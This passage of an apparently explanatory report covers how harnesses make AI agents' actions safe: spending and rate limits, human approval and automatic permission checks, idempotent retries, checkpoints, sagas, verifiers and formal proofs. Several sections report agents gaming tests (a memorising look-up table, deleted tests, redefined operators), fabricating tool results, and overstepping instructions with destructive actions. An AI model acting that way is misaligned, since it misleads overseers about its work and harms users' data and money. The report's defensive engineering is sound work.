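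The harness should count a payment against the limit when it sends the request. If it waited for confirmation, several payments in transit could each appear to fit within the same remaining budget. LeanGuard keeps the amount reserved until the outcome is known.

Limiting the rate of actions gives people time to notice a problem. If the shop allows ten refunds an hour and somebody checks the account every two hours, a fault can affect about 20 refunds before anyone sees it. A harness can also count blocked actions and stop the agent when there are too many. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops its automatic mode and hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

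Limiting the number of records, files or machines a command can affect is better than limiting the number of calls. A call limit does not help when a single call does all the damage, as happened at PocketOS. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal near miss in which an agent tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster.

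### How well human approval works

Many harnesses require a person's approval for actions that no rule allows or forbids. This can stop a wrong action only if the person examines the request, which becomes less likely as requests become more frequent.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are for safe commands, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in a test environment and did not know what the study measured. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

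The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and a catch rate of 5% would still be low even if the estimate were well off.

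The automatic check, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, it missed 17%, usually because it treated a vague request as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn off permission checks altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since they may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

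The content of approval requests matters as well as their number. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A person who sees only the name of a script cannot tell what it will delete. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of these rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

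The shop could therefore require approval only for the few refunds above $200 and show the manager the customer's message, the order and the amount side by side. For work on files, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed their combined effect. Agents using it completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same share as without it, and interrupted the user less often.

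### Backups out of the agent's reach

If a wrong action gets past every other barrier, the loss depends on whether a good copy of the data survives. Zhong and colleagues found that, among the reports where they could tell whether users had recovered their files, 40% involved some permanent loss, and in 23% users recovered nothing.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. Version control often doesn't meet this condition, because git keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where the agent can erase it along with the files. Git also leaves out files the user has told it to ignore, often the large or sensitive ones. The shop could copy its order database to a separate account every hour, using a credential that can add copies but not remove them. An accident would then destroy at most an hour of orders, whereas the only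 copy PocketOS could reach at first left a gap of three months.

Copies cannot recover a refund or make a leaked password secret again. For those actions, the shop depends entirely on the earlier barriers and on what the payment company and the customer are willing to reverse.

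## Retrying, restoring and undoing

Suppose the refund agent requests the $60 refund for the cracked kettle. The payment company pays, but the connection drops before its reply arrives, so the harness adds a timeout error to the context. From the context alone, the refund appears to have failed. If the agent simply sends the request again, the customer receives $120.

An agent can see the same timeout whether its request never arrived, has already taken effect, or is still in transit. It should resend a request that never arrived, but not one that has taken effect. A request still in transit may take effect a minute later, whatever the agent does in the meantime.

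In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents cope when a change takes effect but the reply is lost. They ran each workflow twice, once normally and once with this fault. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the models completed the faulted one correctly only 47% of the time, averaged over three recovery methods. With plain retries, 53% of the faulted runs contained a duplicate change.

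### Keys and rewritten requests

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending $60 is not. An idempotency key can make the payment safe to repeat.

This works only if the service supports keys. Sah and colleagues attached a key to every call that changed something, but the share of runs with a duplicate fell only from 53% to 45%. Only three of the 12 test workflows used services that supported the keys, and those three had no duplicates.

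The retry must also carry the same key as the first attempt. In Li's sandbox, agents reused the original key in 432 retries while the first request was still in transit, and none produced a duplicate. Of 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% produced a duplicate.

Some models also confuse one key with another. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request and its valid key, and the model retried safely all 40 times. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried safely only 10 times, used the wrong key 11 times and left the task unresolved 19 times. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna retried safely 39 times. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, always chose the correct key.

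Having the harness supply the key is therefore safer, but the harness must be able to tell which requests are repeats. If it computes the key from the whole request, a $60 refund and a rewritten $65 refund get different keys. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that computes the key from selected fields and returns the first result for any repeat. If the shop selected only the order number, the $65 request would not cause a second payment, but a customer who returned two items from one order at different times might get only the first refund. A better key for the shop is a number that the harness assigns to each customer request when it fetches the message, and that the model never writes.

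Keys also expire. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), the draft internet standard for them lets each service decide how long to keep a key. The longest possible gap between two attempts therefore has to fit within that period. If the payment company keeps keys for 24 hours and the shop's agent crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday, the old key no longer prevents a second refund.

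### Checking before retrying

The harness can also find out whether an action took effect before it repeats it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool, that does this. For the kettle refund, it would work as follows:

1. The wrapper sends the refund request with a key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a definite failure, the wrapper passes it to the model.
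3. If the outcome is unclear, as after a timeout, the wrapper waits briefly and then runs a read-only check written for this action. Here the check would look for a $60 refund on the kettle order.
4. If the check finds the refund, the wrapper reports success. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and tries again. If the refund is absent, the wrapper resends the request with the same key.
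5. When it runs out of attempts, the wrapper reports failure.

The check has to cover the whole intended effect. An invoice record may exist but lack its amount, so a check that only looks for the record would accept a half-finished action.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper on two simulated tasks with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In the first task, the agent created a customer record, activated it and sent one welcome message. In the second, it recorded an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts after the request had gone out, delays before a change became visible, partly completed actions and conflicts with other changes. The probability of a timeout was 5% at the low fault level, 20% at medium and 35% at high. Each row of the table compares 25 runs without the wrapper with 25 runs that used it.

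| Task and fault level | Success without | Success with | Duplicates without | Duplicates with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activation, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activation, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in every row, although the reductions for activation at the low and medium levels narrowly missed statistical significance. The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the prompt for the other runs told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Every activation run with the wrapper counted as a success, including those with duplicates, so success did not mean that the agent had acted only once.

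In a separate set of activation runs, Mansoor and colleagues tried the check without the retry. The check alone succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from checking.

Newer models often check without a wrapper. Li reimplemented the method and tested it with four models from 2026. For the three strongest, the method barely changed the share of faulted runs in which every action happened exactly once. With GPT-6 Sol, for example, the share went from 79% to 78%. With the weakest model, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, it rose from 59% to 62%.

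Automatic retries did far more harm, reducing exactly-once success in Li's sandbox from 72% to 50%. Many software libraries resend a timed-out request by default, before the model receives any error. A shop should turn off these retries for payments that have no key.

### Why checking cannot settle every case

Li also proves that checking alone cannot rule out duplicates when a request may still be in transit. Suppose an agent always resends a lost request within ten minutes. If a request is delayed and takes an hour to have an effect, every check in the first ten minutes gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it and both requests take effect.

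If the payment company guarantees that no request takes longer than a known time, the agent can wait that long, plus any delay before the ledger shows the payment, and then check whether the payment went through. In Li's test with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that assumed a maximum of 120 seconds achieved exactly-once success in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even assuming a maximum of one hour gave only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Keys that the harness attached automatically gave 94% in 1.5 minutes.

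A look-up that returns out-of-date results can be worse than no look-up. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, frontier models usually asked a human operator, and 13% of faulted actions led to a duplicate. The rate was 28% to 31% when a look-up existed and the models relied on it. The simulated operator always knew the truth, which real staff may not, but the refund agent should still treat "no refund found" as uncertain for as long as the first request could take effect.

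### Faults without an error message

In Kraishan's study of tool faults, agents noticed explicit errors like timeouts far more often than plausible wrong values. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Once per run, a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a plausible but wrong value.

Agents also reported a problem in 27% of trials in which the call had worked, which makes the 59% detection rate for wrong values less reassuring. When Kraishan instructed two Claude models to check every result, they still detected about 60% of wrong values. A check that runs only after an error, like the wrapper's, would miss these wrong values.

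Noticing a fault and responding to it turned out to be separate skills. Models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than similar models without it, but changed their next action 10 points more often. Both groups recovered equally often. These results come from three pairs of models, and an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it was counted as having missed it.

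After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12% to 22% of trials, but they did so with identical arguments in fewer than 2% of trials. Some of these calls may have been legitimate new work, but a duplicate filter that compares whole requests would miss most such repeats.

Agents can also respond to a failed tool by inventing the result it should have returned, as *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes. If an agent makes up a refund confirmation, for example, the harness doesn't retry the refund because it has no failure to act on.

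### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's own state, such as the messages in its context, its plan and the harness's list of finished requests. After a crash, or when a user wants to go back, the harness loads the copy and continues from there. Without one, a crash near the end of the refund queue could force the agent to redo the whole queue.

In durable execution, the harness writes the result of each step to a permanent log as soon as the step finishes. After a crash, it runs its program again from the beginning, but uses the recorded result for each logged step instead of repeating the action. The log must include the model's outputs as well as the tools' replies, because a second call to the model might produce a different request that no longer matches the rest of the log.

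The harness can still crash after the payment company pays a refund but before saving the log entry. The log then contains no refund, so the restarted agent sends another. To prevent this, the harness can save the exact request and its key before sending the request. When it restarts and finds a saved request without a result, it resends that request unchanged, so the payment company recognises the key and doesn't pay twice.

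An ordinary checkpoint restores the agent's memory but doesn't reverse its outside actions, so a refund it has issued stays in the customer's account. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before a transfer it had already made at a simulated bank. In all ten trials the agent paid again, using a new reference number each time, so the bank's duplicate check did not flag the repeat. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. The experiment placed the checkpoint where a repeat was most likely, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including repeated charges and emails sent twice. None of the 12 guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

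Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that restoring a checkpoint does not erase. When the restored agent makes a call, a language model compares it with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the harness returns the old result. If the recipient or amount has changed, the harness blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. The researchers had not built this system, and the language model could make mistakes. The shop should also record used approvals outside the checkpoint, or a restored agent might reuse the manager's approval for a $340 refund.

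Restoring an earlier state often isn't enough, even when no outside action is involved. It would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced.

### Sagas and compensation

When an agent can't erase an action, it may be able to take a second action that reverses the effect. A saga, an idea that database researchers introduced in 1987, divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with such a compensation. Suppose an agent has to book a trip, which is useless unless all three parts are available:

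| Step | Result | Compensation in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | Confirmed | Cancel this flight |
| Book a hotel | Confirmed | Cancel this hotel booking |
| Book a car | Refused | None |

The harness may retry the car booking or try another rental firm. If that fails too, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards through the log because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If the car booking had timed out, the harness would first have to find out whether a car was reserved.

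Compensation doesn't fully restore the earlier state. If an agent cancels a hotel booking, the hotel may charge a fee, and another traveller may already have chosen a different hotel because this one was full. The cancellation can also time out, so it needs its own idempotency key or status check. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that compensation is even harder when several agents work at once, because other agents may already have acted on the booking.

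*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds compensation to existing agents. Its harness logs every tool call. When a call fails, the harness retries it if the fault looks temporary, then prompts a model for an alternative, and finally compensates all completed actions in reverse order. It then adds a report to the context so that the model can choose the next step.

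They compared RAC with a plain agent and with their repaired version of *SagaLLM* (2025), which uses a language model to plan a whole workflow and its compensations in advance. The first three rows below come from τ²-bench, where handing a case to a person could also count as success. In the last two rows, the agent had to book flights for three people one at a time. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two.

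| Test | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| Three flights, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Three flights, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the telecom test, SagaLLM completed 2% of the tasks and handed over most of the rest, while RAC completed 99%. The flight results are too few to rank the systems, but they show that a compensation log did not make even this simple case dependable. SagaLLM also had trouble with failures its plan did not cover. With an unlimited budget, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations on a scheduling problem with a permanently broken machine.

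A more basic weakness of RAC is that it assumes a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensating action for it. This is reasonable for a tool that prints a message on a screen but wrong for one that sends an email. Developers who use such a system should manually mark tools whose side effects can't be undone.

### What to do first and what to leave until last

The order of actions in a plan should depend on how well each one can be undone. Sah and colleagues sort actions into three classes, shown here with examples from the shop.

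| Class | Example | After a later step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Mark an order "refund pending" | Restore the old status |
| Compensable | Order a replacement kettle from a supplier | Cancel it and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | Email the customer | Send a correction |

An action can change class over time. For example, the shop can cancel a gift voucher only until the customer spends it. A card refund is best treated as irreversible, because the shop can only ask the customer to return the money.

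The agent should start with look-ups and approvals, then make reversible changes, then compensable ones, and leave irreversible actions until everything that could stop the job has succeeded. Among compensable steps, the one most likely to fail should usually come first. Suppose the flight booking fails 2% of the time, the hotel 3% and the car 10%. Booking them in that order leads to about 22 cancellations per 100 trips on average, compared with about six in the opposite order.

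A harness can enforce part of this order. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) carries out reversible actions at once but holds irreversible ones until the whole transaction is ready. When the agent calls the email tool, it receives a message that the email is queued. If a booking then fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 workflows that ended in cancellation, so no email should have gone out. Atomix sent none, while ordinary sagas sent 400 and checkpoint replay sent 200. Two older methods also sent none once the researchers set them up to hold email, so the benefit comes from holding the action, not from Atomix itself. The benefit also depends on classifying tools correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 emails went out.

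In a separate test on τ-bench retail tasks, every tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, far more than in a real service. Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes, and checkpoint replay completed 53%. The other six methods, including sagas, completed at most 7%. Checkpoint replay can therefore work well when finishing the task matters most, even though it does not prevent unwanted emails.

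No harness can make two irreversible actions at separate companies succeed or fail together. For example, the payment company may accept a refund and the email service may then reject the message to the customer. The refund agent should therefore issue the refund first and email the customer only after the payment is confirmed, because it can send an email late but cannot take back one announcing a refund that never happened.

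## Checking results against something outside the model

The shop cannot take back a refund, so it needs to find a wrong amount before paying it. If the refund agent only rereads its own notes, it may confirm its own mistake. A better check compares the result with an oracle, a source of truth such as the order database, a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs.

### The verification loop

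Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, divides such a check into four stages. For a refund, they could work as follows:

1. Execute: the model writes a request for a $60 refund, and the harness holds it.
2. Observe: ordinary code reads the price from the order database, without using the model's notes.
3. Compare: the code compares the requested amount with the price.
4. Correct: if the two differ, the harness returns the request to the model with both figures and checks the new version. If they match, the payment goes out.

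Dastidar considers the second stage the most important because the process that made a mistake often cannot detect it. But the separate route has to avoid repeating the original mistake, as is also true when an agent re-reads its environment.

A verifier can miss errors and can also flag correct work. Suppose a step is right with probability *p*. The verifier flags a share *c* of wrong steps (the catch rate), and the agent repairs a share *r* of those. The verifier also flags a share *f* of correct steps (the false-alarm rate), and each needless correction breaks the step with probability *b*. (The letters *r* and *f* meant something else in the three-state model of recovery.)

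A correct step stays correct unless the verifier flags it and the correction breaks it, which leaves *p*(1 − *fb*). A wrong step becomes right if the verifier flags it and the agent repairs it, which adds (1 − *p*)*cr*. The chance that a step is right after the check is therefore

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*,

and a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability (*p*′)ⁿ. The loop helps only if (1 − *p*)*cr* is greater than *pfb*. The table applies the formula to an agent that gets 95% of steps right.

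| Verifier | Steps right after the check | Ten-step runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| *c* = 0.20, *r* = 0.75, no false alarms | 95.75% | 65% |
| The same, with *f* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.2 | 94.8% | 59% |
| *c* = 0.90, *r* = 0.75, no false alarms | 98.4% | 85% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the third verifier does slightly more harm than good. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones 19 to one, so needless corrections break 0.95% of all steps, while useful ones repair 0.75%.

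The same verifier does more damage to a better agent. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, the third verifier reduces ten-step success from 90% to 83%, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct steps to break. A team should measure a verifier's rates again whenever it changes the model. The team can also send flagged steps to a person instead of the model, so that a false alarm takes up staff time but rarely breaks a correct step.

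### One company's test of its own product

Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of Leni, which sells an AI business analyst. The paper reports tests of that product on three benchmarks in March and April 2026.

| Benchmark | What the loop checks | Base model | Leni | Gain from the loop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench Verified, 400 tasks | Recalculated cell values | 80.25% | 91.25% | 1.5 points |
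| GAIA, 165 questions | Each step's output, against a plan | About 60% | 75.2% | About 1 point |
| BullshitBench, 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the question's premises are real | 87% | 97% | Not separated |
| BullshitBench, 100 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same | 91% | 98% | Not separated |

The spreadsheet loop has the strongest external check. Claude Opus 4.6 edits each workbook through a software library that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them, so Claude has no access to the results while editing. The office program LibreOffice then recalculates the workbook, and separate code reads the values back. A small model that Leni trained for this job compares these values with the task. If it flags a problem, Claude corrects the workbook and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

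This loop produced only 1.5 of the 11 points gained on spreadsheets, by correcting six tasks that would otherwise have failed. The other 9.5 points came from better prompts and the rest of the harness. This split is approximate because the 80.25% baseline is a public leaderboard's figure for Claude with a three-line prompt, and Leni did not rerun that test.

The loop ran on 397 of the 400 tasks. The workbook was wrong in 40 of them, and the verifier flagged eight of those, a catch rate of 20%. Claude repaired six of the eight (75%). The verifier flagged none of the 357 correct workbooks. The same rates appear in the second row of the earlier table, where they apply to single steps rather than whole tasks.

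Because these counts are small, the standard 95% intervals are wide, from about 11% to 35% for the catch rate and from 41% to 93% for the repair rate. The false-alarm rate may not be zero either. Dastidar reports that Claude changed its output and entered a second round on 26 tasks, but doesn't explain how this fits with only eight flags. If some of the other 18 started with a needless flag, there were false alarms.

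The verifier missed 32 errors even though LibreOffice calculates formulas reliably. Recalculation gives a cell's value, but the small model still has to judge whether that value is what the user asked for. Dastidar suspects a rule-based comparison would have caught many of the missed errors, but has not yet sorted them by cause. If the verifier had flagged all 32 and Claude had repaired three-quarters of them, the score would have risen by another 6 points.

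Leni also tried having Claude check its own workbooks in place of the small model. The number of rescued tasks fell from six to two, which Dastidar attributes to a model's tendency to rationalise what it has just written. This is plausible, but the evidence is a difference of four tasks in one run. Even if the two rescued tasks were among the original six, four differences in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The small model also had special training, which may explain why it rescued more tasks. Leni did not test a large model that had not written the workbooks, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

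The other benchmarks provide less evidence about outside checks. On GAIA, both the base score and the loop's share are internal estimates. Dastidar corrected an earlier company figure of 77.6%, which had mixed results from single attempts with the best of several. GAIA's answers are also public. Seven correct runs came across sites hosting them, and counting those runs as failures would lower the 75.2% score to 70.9%.

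BullshitBench contains questions about invented methods and facts. No outside source settles these questions, so the loop relies on a model's judgement. In a separate test, the system refused none of 100 legitimate expert questions, although those questions did not imitate the benchmark's tricks.

Dastidar advises treating differences below about 3 points as unresolved, because scores vary between runs. Both estimates of the loop's own contribution are smaller than that. Nobody outside Leni has replicated the work, and the company has not released its small models or their training data. The formula also predicts that a loop helps more on longer chains, but these results don't test that prediction.

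### Software tests as an oracle

Tests are a convenient way to check a coding agent's work because the harness can run them without a model. Each test supplies an input and the output a correct program should give. For the shop's refund code, one test might supply a $60 kettle delivered nine days ago and require a $60 refund.

A language model can also write the expected output, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that the model may get it wrong. If the agent believes that the shop's 30 days run from the order date instead of the delivery date, it may make the same mistake in the code and the tests, and the code will pass. Some systems have a separate agent write the tests, but if both agents use the same model, they can misread the rule in the same way.

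Even if every test is correct, there may be too few to catch wrong solutions. The EvalPlus project added tests to two standard sets of programming problems, and far fewer solutions then passed.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests can overstate how well an agent's code works on larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined these features, which the specification already required to work together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test needed both in one query.

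Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the pass rate on hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap was at most 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on some programs over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and further rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

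One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line look-up table that had memorised the test inputs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning the agent raised its test score without meeting the real goal. That label fits the look-up table, but an agent that tries and fails to make the features work together leaves the same kind of gap, so the figures don't measure how often agents take deliberate shortcuts. They do show that a developer who relies on the visible tests can badly overestimate how well a large program works.

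ImpossibleBench, which *Who Verifies the Builder?* also describes, isolates shortcuts more clearly. Its tests contradict the written specification, so any program that passes them must violate the specification. Agents passed by deleting tests and redefining operators, among other methods. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists similar behaviour on ordinary repair tasks, such as altering the test environment, changing the expected outputs, or writing code that works only for the examples in the tests.

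The harness can prevent some of this by restoring the test files from a protected copy before the final run and keeping some tests hidden. Hidden tests lose their value if the harness reports each failure and lets the agent try again, because the agent can then fit its code to those tests too.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Tests cover a limited number of inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules.

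Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects the invalid proof and the agent has to try again. In the loop formula's terms, the kernel catches practically all invalid proofs and raises practically no false alarms. Failed attempts use up only computing time, so pass@k is the relevant measure of the model. If each attempt at a theorem has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one valid proof.

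In August 2026, a team of Anthropic's Claude agents used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the original proof in 1995, after reviewers found a serious gap in an earlier version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents wrote the formal proof in 11 days and that it contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

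According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform developed by Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could prove a theorem by assuming simpler statements, which other agents then had to prove. It needed to know the statements but not their proofs. Lean checked every proof, so an agent could not pass an invalid one to the rest of the team.

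An agent could still pass on a false statement. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but others might waste days trying to prove it or building on it. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before work on it started. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. If nobody had found the mistake, it would have wasted time, but it could not have made the final theorem wrong.

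### Checking the whole proof, and the checker

Prove2Me compiles each proof separately, using only the statements it depends on. In the two days after the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, Anthropic's team recompiled every theorem and then built the whole proof as one project. The build fails if the result depends on an unproved placeholder or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

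An outside tool then confirmed that the theorem was the intended one and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. A second kernel, written independently in another language, also accepted the proof. Anthropic published the files, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat these checks without trusting the company or its model.

The check on axioms guards against a weakness described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The weakness was a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole original. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from that contradiction.

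The kernel itself was sound. The false proof used an option that makes Lean trust compiled code, which adds an extra axiom. Anyone who lists the theorem's axioms in Lean can see the extra one, and a build that allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

A valid proof can also take a lot of work to maintain. An upgrade of Lean and its main library changed about a quarter of the Fermat proof files, and Anthropic reports that 5,672 of them needed individual repair. A shop that proved its refund code correct would face similar work, on a far smaller scale, whenever it changed the code.

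### Proofs about software

A team can prove properties of programs in the same way. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches software for bugs by running it on many generated inputs.

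These proofs are about the compiled code that a computer runs, so they don't rely on the compiler to translate the source code correctly. Leip (2026) explains this advantage over proofs about source code in connection with a similar project, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

Proving that a program computes the right answer usually takes more work than proving that it avoids one kind of fault. Suppose the shop has code that adds up a list of refunds. The specification requires the result to equal the sum of the list. The proof also needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that after *i* passes, the running total equals the sum of the first *i* refunds. It holds at the start, when both are zero, and each pass preserves it by adding the next refund. After the last pass, the total therefore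 equals the sum of the whole list.

In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), agents develop the program, the invariants and the proof together. An automatic solver handles the routine parts of the proof, and agents attempt the rest in Lean. If an agent decides that a part cannot be proved, the system revises the program or the invariants and keeps the earlier proofs that still apply.

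With Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the best version solved 74% of the tasks on the Verina benchmark and 62% on the Clever-Loom benchmark. It could use up to 16 agents per task, with 32 turns each. On Verina, a task also counted as solved if an agent proved that no program could meet its specification, and most of the models found 12 such tasks.

Harder programs needed human help. The system verified Heapsort, a standard sorting algorithm, using 357 subagents, but only after the researchers had divided the program into three parts and written a specification for each. It did not complete Quicksort or Mergesort under the same conditions.

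An early version had scored higher by avoiding the intended task. Gloeckle and colleagues wanted programs that work through data with loops and changing variables, but many solutions called ready-made Lean functions that did the calculation. Such a program can satisfy its formal specification, which doesn't restrict how the program works. After they added a language model to reject these solutions, GPT-5's score on Verina fell from 75.1% to 51.9%.

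### Whether the specification says what was wanted

The kernel confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. For software, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that this doesn't establish whether the formal description matches the actual program, or whether the specification expresses what people want from the program.

An LLM that describes a program in formal language can leave out an error case or describe a different program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program. Proofs about compiled code avoid this problem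 if the formal model of the processor is accurate.

A specification can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark example in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9, or 45. The model added the condition that *x* is a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any conclusion follows from a premise that is never true, so the false claim became provable.

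In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus work for a formal-verification company, which has a commercial interest in the view that specifications need experts, but these figures come from other researchers.

The gap was easier to close for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement takes one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. Software rarely has such a short and complete specification. The proofs in the project on 123 libraries show, for example, that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is a strong guarantee against a common kind of security flaw, but it doesn't establish that the library gives the right answers.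 Keles (2026) warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems with that label can still have bugs.

Sometimes ordinary software can derive the specification from an existing program. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that does this for translations from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean. The tool reads the original code and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, so no model has to interpret what the code is for. But if the original contains a mistake, a faithful translation keeps it. Where a model has written the formal description, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running it and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This can find mismatches with little effort, though it proves nothing about other inputs.

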